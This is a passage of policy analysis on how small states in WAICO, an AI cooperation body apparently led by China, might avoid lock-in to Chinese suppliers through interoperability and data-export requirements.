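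This reply works better for Brazil than for Laos. Running two systems means paying for two sets of skills, and a small ministry may have only three engineers. Chinese state loans often require the borrower to hire Chinese contractors, which removes the choice. American pressure can also remove it, because a country that loses access to American chips for working with China has one supplier left. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of competition between the United States and its allies and China, predicts that even middle powers will struggle to make credible claims to technological sovereignty, and most WAICO signatories are much weaker than middle powers.

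Members could use the organisation itself to limit the danger, because its functions include promoting interoperability, which means making products from different suppliers work together. They could switch suppliers more cheaply if they insisted that every system on the matching platform let customers export their data and connect other companies' software. Adopting one Chinese supplier's interfaces as the common standard would instead make switching harder for all of them. China's companies would gain from that, but China has only one vote in the Council, and the members that would bear the cost could outvote it.
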